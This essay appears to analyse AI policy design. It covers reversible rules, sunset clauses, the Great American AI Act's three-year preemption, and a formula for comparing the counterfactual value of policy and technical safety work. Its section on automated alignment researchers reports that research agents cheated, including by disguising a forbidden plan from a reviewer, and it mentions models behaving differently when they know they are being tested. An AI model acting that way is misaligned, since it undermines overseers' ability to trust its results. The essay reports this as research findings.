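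They reject heavier rules largely because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. They also warn that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect. But they don't trust markets alone either, because a government that ignores AI until an emergency may regulate in a panic and do industry a lot of damage without protecting the public.

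In the worked example, every ten percentage points that these preparations add to the chance of a timely later rule are worth 0.6. That is a good return if the preparations take few resources. But the later rule needs votes as well as expertise, and Winter and Bullock deal more fully with expertise. They point out that only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023. They use this figure to argue against blocking state laws, but it is also a reason to doubt that Congress would act in time after waiting. Keith reports that on a panel in December 2026, neither Fiefia, the Utah legislator, nor Butler, the privacy advocate, expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year.

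Governments can move faster when alarmed. Trump signed his order on testing about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, though he asked only for voluntary access. Better information could cause such alarm earlier, while there is still time to respond. This is probably the strongest reason to think the strategy would increase political will as well as competence.

The preparations can also be lost. Trump ended the reporting requirement that Winter and Bullock praise, and the center for AI testing has since lost two directors and stopped publishing. Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish the center in law and give it more money. So even a strategy of keeping options open needs a few measures that the next president can't easily undo.

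### When a pause can't be undone

A government can often repeal a rule more easily than it can undo the rule's effects. The AI researcher Nora Belrose raised this problem in 2023, when she argued against campaigns for a moratorium on AI research. She thought governments were unlikely to agree on an effective global pause. Even if they did, she expected it to do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would increase the risk of a permanent global tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe.

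If she is right, comparing a temporary pause with a permanent disaster is misleading. Even if the pause lasted only ten years, officials might refuse to give up the power to monitor computing everywhere. Enforcement would also have to become more intrusive as chips get smaller and cheaper, because people could train a dangerous model in more places.

Supporters of a treaty can answer that states have verified arms limits without creating a world government. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for years. But those inspectors only had to count weapons at known military sites, while chips are in ordinary commercial use. An AI treaty would be less intrusive if inspectors could limit themselves to the largest data centres. Belrose gives a reason to weigh the risk of tyranny from enforcement powers against the danger from AI, but she did not estimate that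 risk, so she has not shown that it is greater.

Belrose's other objection applies to a pause in only some countries, which she considered more realistic. Most proposals would stop companies from training stronger models but allow chips to keep improving. She assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every two and a half years, which means it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use these gains immediately, and capabilities might jump faster than safety researchers could handle. She doubted that politicians would lift it gradually, because the countries outside the pause would be catching up.

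Being able to reverse a rule is useful because people keep learning about AI, and a pause could slow that learning. Belrose argued that during a pause, alignment researchers would be stuck testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Later events partly support her, since Anthropic discovered how badly a model's awareness of being tested could distort its test results by studying Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much later model. But people who want a pause think some experiments are too dangerous to run, and a pause would give researchers more time to study the models they already have.

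Winter and Bullock share some of the fear of state power. They left wider emergency powers out of their proposals, and they cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that officials can use such powers against a company that has broken no law. They prefer measures like better testing, which help a government protect people without giving it much more power to threaten them.

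### Companies that expect a rule to vanish

The main drawback of a reversible rule is that companies may not prepare for it properly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can comply either by building a secure system once for $12 million or by paying $5 million a year for a stopgap. The system is cheaper if the rule lasts four years, but the stopgap is cheaper if the rule is repealed after two, so a company that expects early repeal has a reason to choose the stopgap. If the stopgap gives less protection, the public is less safe even while the rule is in force.

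Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, found this effect among American electricity companies. Many states require utilities to get part of their power from renewable sources. Some of these states had earlier passed laws to restructure their electricity industry and then repealed them. In those states, the renewable requirements led to significantly less investment in new renewable plants than in other states, apparently because investors expected legislators to reverse themselves again.

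This evidence is indirect, because states that reverse their policies may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. Power plants also take decades to pay for themselves, so their owners have more to lose from repeal than most AI companies do. Writing a safety framework requires little long-term investment, and even a short-lived rule can get companies to do it. The risk of repeal should matter more for security against foreign intelligence services, which may require new buildings, equipment and working routines.

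In the worked example, suppose half-hearted compliance reduces the loss that the rule prevents in the first period from 40 to 30, at the same cost. The first period is then worth −4 and the reversible rule is worth 2 in total, so waiting with an even chance of acting later becomes the better choice. A government could limit this damage by announcing what evidence would lead it to end the rule. Companies could then invest based on what they believe about the risk, with less need to guess who will win the next election.

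### Sunset clauses, reviews and adjustable thresholds

Legislators can make a law easier to correct in several ways. The main difference is in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Device | If nobody acts | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends on a set date | A needed rule can lapse | Three-year limit on overriding state laws in the Great American AI Act draft |
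| Review date | The rule continues unchanged | Legislators can ignore the review | Yearly advice on definitions in the same draft |
| Threshold set by a regulator | The rule continues with the old threshold | Officials can weaken it without a vote | Winter and Bullock's proposal for defining frontier models |

Freitas-Groff thinks most laws last because people stop paying attention to them. With a sunset clause, a law that nobody cares about expires instead. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, recommended temporary laws for newly recognised risks, where legislators can expect to know more by the time they decide again. Kysar (2011), writing mainly about taxes in *Lasting Legislation*, objected that every deadline gives interest groups another chance to bargain. This is a particular worry for AI safety because AI companies can afford to send lobbyists to every renewal and the public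 mostly can't.

Congress has used sunset clauses with mixed results. It passed a ten-year ban on some semi-automatic weapons in 1994 and let it lapse in 2004. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set an expiry date for 16 surveillance provisions, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about threats without antitrust liability, lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), objections to the government's cybersecurity agency helped delay a long-term renewal. Those objections had little bearing on whether companies should share warnings, so the deadline did not make legislators judge this law on its merits.

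A review date avoids accidental lapses. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act draft would have the director of the center for AI testing advise every year, starting by January 2028, on whether to update key definitions. Companies could plan on the rule continuing, which should reduce the problem that Fabrizio found. But legislators may not read a review, and then an outdated rule stays in place.

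Letting a regulator set the threshold makes corrections faster. Winter and Bullock use California's vetoed SB 1047 to show why this might be necessary. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the figure would have taken a new bill. The example is slightly oversimplified, because SB 1047 also covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and DeepSeek's base model probably used far fewer, so a regulator would have needed power over both numbers.

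Winter and Bullock admit that agencies answer to voters less directly than legislatures do. Agencies' flexibility also makes a policy gain easier to lose. An administration that dislikes a rule could raise the threshold until the rule covers nobody, and most people would never hear about the change.

The choice between a sunset clause and a review depends on whether it would be worse to let a needed rule lapse or to keep an unneeded one. In the worked example, the first mistake loses 6 on average and the second loses 8, so a sunset clause is a little better if both are equally likely. When the possible loss rises above 50, a review becomes the better choice. A cheap rule against catastrophic risk should therefore usually continue, with regular reviews, until someone repeals it. Sunset clauses suit measures that are expensive or give officials dangerous powers, including the kind that worried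 Belrose. For example, the Secretary of Commerce could renew the FRONTIER Act's 90-day emergency orders only after a new finding of imminent risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

### Three years in the Great American AI Act

Section 121 of the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have overridden state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. Unusually, the draft applied a sunset clause to this override, which would have expired after three years. The summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte mentions no expiry date for the duties the draft would have placed on developers, such as publishing a safety framework and paying for outside audits. If Congress did nothing further, the states would get their powers back and the federal duties would continue.

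For supporters of regulation, that is a much better deal than the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025. It also partly answers Winter and Bullock's main complaint about the moratorium, that Congress would have blocked state laws without replacing them. Under the draft, states could still have regulated how people use AI, but the federal duties did not replace everything the draft would have overridden. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the clause would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on watermarks.

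More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the clause, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). They wrote that Congress would override state laws on AI development without a federal framework to replace them. They exaggerated about frontier safety, where the draft had borrowed much of its content from the states, but their criticism was fair for subjects like copyright and discrimination. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argued that for self-government, people must be able to respond to the technology "in real time".

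Fiefia objected to the time limit by saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Keith reports that he said this in December about a "Frontier AI Act", but the remark fits the June draft better, because the summary of the July bill of nearly that name lists no time limit. Fiefia has a good case. Leading models went from one-hour tasks to tasks of at least 16 hours on METR's tests in thirteen months, and the clause would have lasted almost three times as long. A state that discovered a new danger in the first month would have to persuade Congress to act or wait for the clause to end, and by then the harm might be permanent.

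The clause would also have restrained the legislatures most likely to act. Democrats won full control of six more states in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress on AI. In the worked example, waiting is worthwhile because a needed rule might still pass later, and blocking these states makes that less likely. Congress could have reduced this problem by making an exception for newly discovered catastrophic risks, or by ending the override early if federal officials missed their deadlines for putting the new duties into effect.

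Three years might have been too short for the companies. A developer that wanted a single national standard would have had to prepare for the return of state rules almost as soon as the federal rules were working. Congress could have renewed the override, and companies would have had good reason to push for that. But renewal would have required a new law to pass both chambers, and opponents would have needed to block it in only one.

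## Comparing policy and technical work by the difference each makes over time

To compare policy and technical work, a funder needs to know how much each reduces risk, in which years, and how much of that reduction would have happened anyway. A result can last without having made any difference. A law that stays in force for a century might have passed without the campaign for it, and developers might never use a safety method that stays in print for as long.

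### One measure for both

For any project, policy or technical, the difference it makes is

D = Σₜ [E₁(t) × P₁(t) − E₀(t) × P₀(t)]

Here t is a year, and Σ means adding up over all the years that matter. P₁(t) is the chance that the law is in force, or the method in use, in year t if people do the work, and P₀(t) is the chance if they don't. E₁(t) is the effect of the law or method while it is in force or in use, for example how many percentage points it takes off the chance of a catastrophe that year. E₀(t) is the effect of whatever version would exist without the work, which may be weaker.

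If both versions work equally well, the bracket simplifies to E(t) × [P₁(t) − P₀(t)]. The difference between the two chances is the counterfactual persistence, which was about 40 percentage points for the policies in Freitas-Groff's close referendums. E can be negative, so a harmful rule counts against the campaign that won it, and an early repeal limits the damage. To rank projects, the funder would divide each project's D by its cost.

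### An example at year three

All the inputs here are assumptions. An executive order has a 0.5 chance of being in force in year three if a group campaigns for it, and a 0.2 chance if the group does nothing. The campaign therefore raises the chance by 0.3.

If other researchers would take two years on average to find a technical result, and their chance of finding it in any given month stays the same until they do, the chance that they still haven't found it after t years is e^(−t/2). At year three, this is about 0.22. If the result also has an even chance of still suiting current models, and developers use half of the results that do, the difference it makes that year is 0.22 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06, roughly a fifth of the order's.

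Under other assumptions, the technical work makes the larger difference. If others would need ten years on average to reach the same result, the chance that they would still lack it at year three is e^(−0.3), or 0.74. If the result can't become obsolete and has a 0.9 chance of being in use, the work's difference at that point is about 0.67. If a new president has revoked the order by then, the campaign's difference is 0.

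| Case at year three | Chance with the work | Chance without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, first assumptions | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Technical result, first assumptions | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Order, revoked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Technical result, second assumptions | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

Under the first assumptions, the technical result falls short of an order worth 0.3 even if nobody else would ever find it, because its chance of being in use is only 0.25. If it can't become obsolete and has a 0.9 chance of adoption, it beats the order when others would need more than about 2.7 years to find it.

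This comparison leaves out the size of each effect and its cost, so a funder can't use it alone to decide where to put money. If the technical result removed six times as much risk as the order while in use, it would come out slightly ahead even at 0.06. If the research also cost ten times as much as the campaign, the order would be the better buy again. People's guesses about both quantities for AI could easily differ by more than these factors of six and ten.

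If a technical result would have arrived an average of two years later without its inventors, they added two years of its effect, even if every developer uses the method forever. The chance that the result would still be missing without them shrinks every year, and those yearly chances add up to two years over the whole future. If work on a policy makes it 40 percentage points more likely to be in force every year, that work adds two years of the policy's effect after five years and 40 years after a century.

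### How soon others would find the same thing

Most of the evidence about this delay comes from other sciences. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) noted thousands of cases in which scientists had independently made the same discovery. He inferred that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people work on the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other scientists made again.

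People who cite Merton tend to leave out his conditions. Historians usually don't know how many other people worked on the same problem as a discoverer and failed. If funders avoid duplication by paying only one or two teams, he wrote, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable" for some time. That could easily happen in AI safety, where a topic may depend on a handful of people. His theory also doesn't specify how long the delay would be. In a passage quoted in *Revolutions in Chemistry*, he counted discoveries as simultaneous in "social and cultural time" even when they were far apart on the calendar.

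Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the idea on 12,564 influential papers from 1900 to 2020. Each had largely displaced the work it built on, in that later researchers cited it instead. Li and colleagues counted a multiple discovery when several papers displaced the same older one, as when Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 both reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of proof. They conclude that breakthroughs do come in multiples. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same discovery, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears.

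Lists of famous coincidences also omit the discoveries that only one team made. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) avoided this problem by studying structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared database, which keeps it hidden until about the time of publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had finished the same structure without knowing about each other. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 5% of projects.

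In a survey, 822 biologists put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, but the actual rate was about 3%. If AI researchers have similar fears, they may overestimate how replaceable their work is. The 5% figure is an undercount, though, because it leaves out rivals who were further behind or gave up.

In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy used such figures to make a rough forecast. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. Important ideas attract more people, so their yearly chance is higher. At 10% a year, Clancy's illustrative figure, the chance that an idea is still unpublished after 20 years falls to 12%.

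In the worked example, a 10% chance each year means an average delay of about ten years, and a 2.5% chance means about 40. A two-year delay requires a chance of nearly 40% a year. The record of other sciences is therefore closer to the assumptions that favoured the technical result. But AI is a crowded field with short projects, and companies want many of the same methods that safety researchers do. Christiano himself argued that companies would have adopted something like RLHF before long.

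Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance was not obvious beforehand, since few people were trying to make them. A safety researcher can therefore add more by working on a neglected problem, but developers may neglect the solution too. Merton pointed out that scientists often ignored a published finding until somebody rediscovered it, so a second discovery can help get the first one used.

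### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems that do research could greatly shorten the delay. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery of users and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing each for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and sharing their results.

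Each fault had three to five public benchmarks. An agent's score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

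For all ten faults, the top method improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly persisted under Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

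The contest favored the agents. People submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better than the volunteers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. They work at or with Anthropic, which makes Claude, so a replication elsewhere would be valuable.

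In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only around 2,400 examples, the Opus model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise that same score, and the released model's training had to address far more than ten faults.

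If these results hold up, P₀ rises quickly for work of this kind. Any well-funded lab may soon be able to rediscover in a few days a training method that raises a model's score on a safety benchmark, so the person who finds it first adds very little. People add more by recognising faults and building benchmarks for them, which somebody had to do before the agents could start. Chen and colleagues say that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is new or rare.

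Automated research may do worst where it would be most useful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results people can't easily check. Agents could then produce a convincing but seriously flawed safety case without meaning any harm, and developers would wrongly believe that they had succeeded. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but some had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

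The experiment also gives premise 2 some support. In a test on flattery, leaving out the survey of published research cut the agents' score from 29.4% to 20.7%, although each figure comes from a single run. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, which descends from the 2017 work on human comparisons. Automated researchers used papers that people wrote years ago, and any future agent can use them again.

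### When only the next few years count

Some people expect one dangerous period, perhaps when a company first builds a system that nobody can control. On that view, E(t) is large around that date and close to zero afterwards, either because the world has come through safely or because it is too late. A rule that lasts until then does about as much good as one that lasts fifty years longer.

Suppose an order makes a difference of 0.3 until it lapses in year five, and researchers finish a method in year four that others would have found ten years later on average. The method's chance of being in use is again 0.9. If the danger comes in year three, the order makes a difference of 0.3 and the method makes none, because it isn't finished. If the danger comes in year ten, the order has lapsed and the method makes a difference of 0.9 × e^(−0.6), or about 0.49.

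Nobody knows the date, so the funder has to weight the two cases by their probability. With a 60% chance of year three and a 40% chance of year ten, the order is worth 0.18 and the method 0.20. With 65% and 35%, the order is worth more than the method. Two funders who agree about everything else can therefore rank policy and technical work differently because their forecasts differ by five percentage points.

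A near date favours only some policies, and it also favours technical work that developers can use at once, such as probes that run on existing models. A law that takes effect after the date, or a promise that a company drops when its models become dangerous, is worth as little as a technical method that arrives too late. Lintz's advice to discount slow plans heavily applies to both policy and technical work.

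### Ideas and practices side by side

P₁ and P₀ are the chances that a practice is in force or in use. An idea reduces risk only by making some later practice more likely or more effective.

| | Idea | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A definition, threshold or procedure in a legal text. It survives revocation, as the threshold of 10^26 operations did. | A rule that officials apply. It ends through revocation, expiry or neglect, as Biden's reporting duty did. |
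| Technical work | A published method or finding. It stays in print, but may not suit later models or find a user, like the quantilizer. | A method that developers run on real systems. It ends when they switch it off or it stops working, like OpenAI's first detector of AI text. |

Supporters of technical work often credit a paper with the later research it makes possible. To be consistent, they would also have to credit a revoked executive order with whatever it contributed to later laws. That contribution was probably small for Executive Order 14110, but many papers also add little beyond what other researchers would soon have found.

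### How each kind of work depends on the other

A government body can produce technical results that outlast it. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute released Inspect, its software for testing language models. Anyone may use or change the code for free, and the version of Petri that Chen and colleagues cite runs on it. If the government closed the institute, people could keep using Inspect for as long as somebody maintained it.

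The campaign for the institute therefore deserves only some of the credit for Inspect. Without Inspect, researchers would have managed with the model-testing software other groups had already released, or written something else.

Technical work also makes some rules possible. Trump's June 2026 order on testing, for example, relies on a benchmark of cyber capabilities. If researchers had not learned how to measure those capabilities, officials would have had to use a cruder measure, such as the amount of computation used in training.

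Because of this dependence, a funder can't always value the two kinds of work separately. For example, developers might have a 90% chance of adopting a safeguard if a law requires it and a 10% chance otherwise. The law might have a 50% chance of being in force with a campaign and a 20% chance without one.

| Work done | Chance that the safeguard is in use |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Campaign only | 0, because the safeguard does not exist |
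| Research only | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 |

These figures are invented too. The campaign adds nothing alone but adds 0.24 once the research is done, almost as much as the research adds alone. A funder who judged each project as if the other didn't exist would reject the campaign and lose nearly half the possible benefit. The text watermark is a real example. OpenAI had a working one for years before EU law led it to switch one on.

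Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, makes a broader case for doing both policy and technical work in an essay from his series "How do we solve the alignment problem?" He argues that technical researchers need time to make each generation of AI safe before companies build the next. He therefore supports "capability restraint", his term for slowing or steering AI development, through domestic regulation and international agreements.

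Carlsmith largely accepts that policy gains are easy to lose. He expects several decades of restraint to be difficult, partly because new political leaders may pull out of an agreement. But he thinks even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference if people use the time for alignment research. A policy that lasts only a few years can delay the dangerous date, so that methods that would have come too late are ready when developers need them.

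Carlsmith also estimates roughly how large the benefit must be. Delay has a downside, because safe and very powerful AI might prevent other disasters and many ordinary deaths. He puts the annual risk of existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1%, and an average person's annual risk of dying at about 0.75%. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that for at least a few years, though he has no measurements of how fast their work reduces the risk.

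An agreement between governments might also hold better than company promises have. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if only your country rushes to build superintelligence, 60% if only its rival does, and 10% if neither does. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so holding back may be in your own interest too. Each side could then keep to the agreement without enforcement. But this works only while both governments believe in the danger, and Carlsmith notes that a leader who doesn't will rush whatever the other side does.

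He rejects the view that the AI safety community should more or less give up on technical work and put almost everything into restraint. He thinks even people who expect alignment to be hard should keep trying, above all to make automated alignment researchers safe. He works for an AI company, so he has a stake in that conclusion, though he also says that companies should have to prove their systems safe to a neutral third party before going ahead, which is far more than the law now requires. He argues for serious effort on both technical work and restraint, but doesn't say how to divide additional funding between them.
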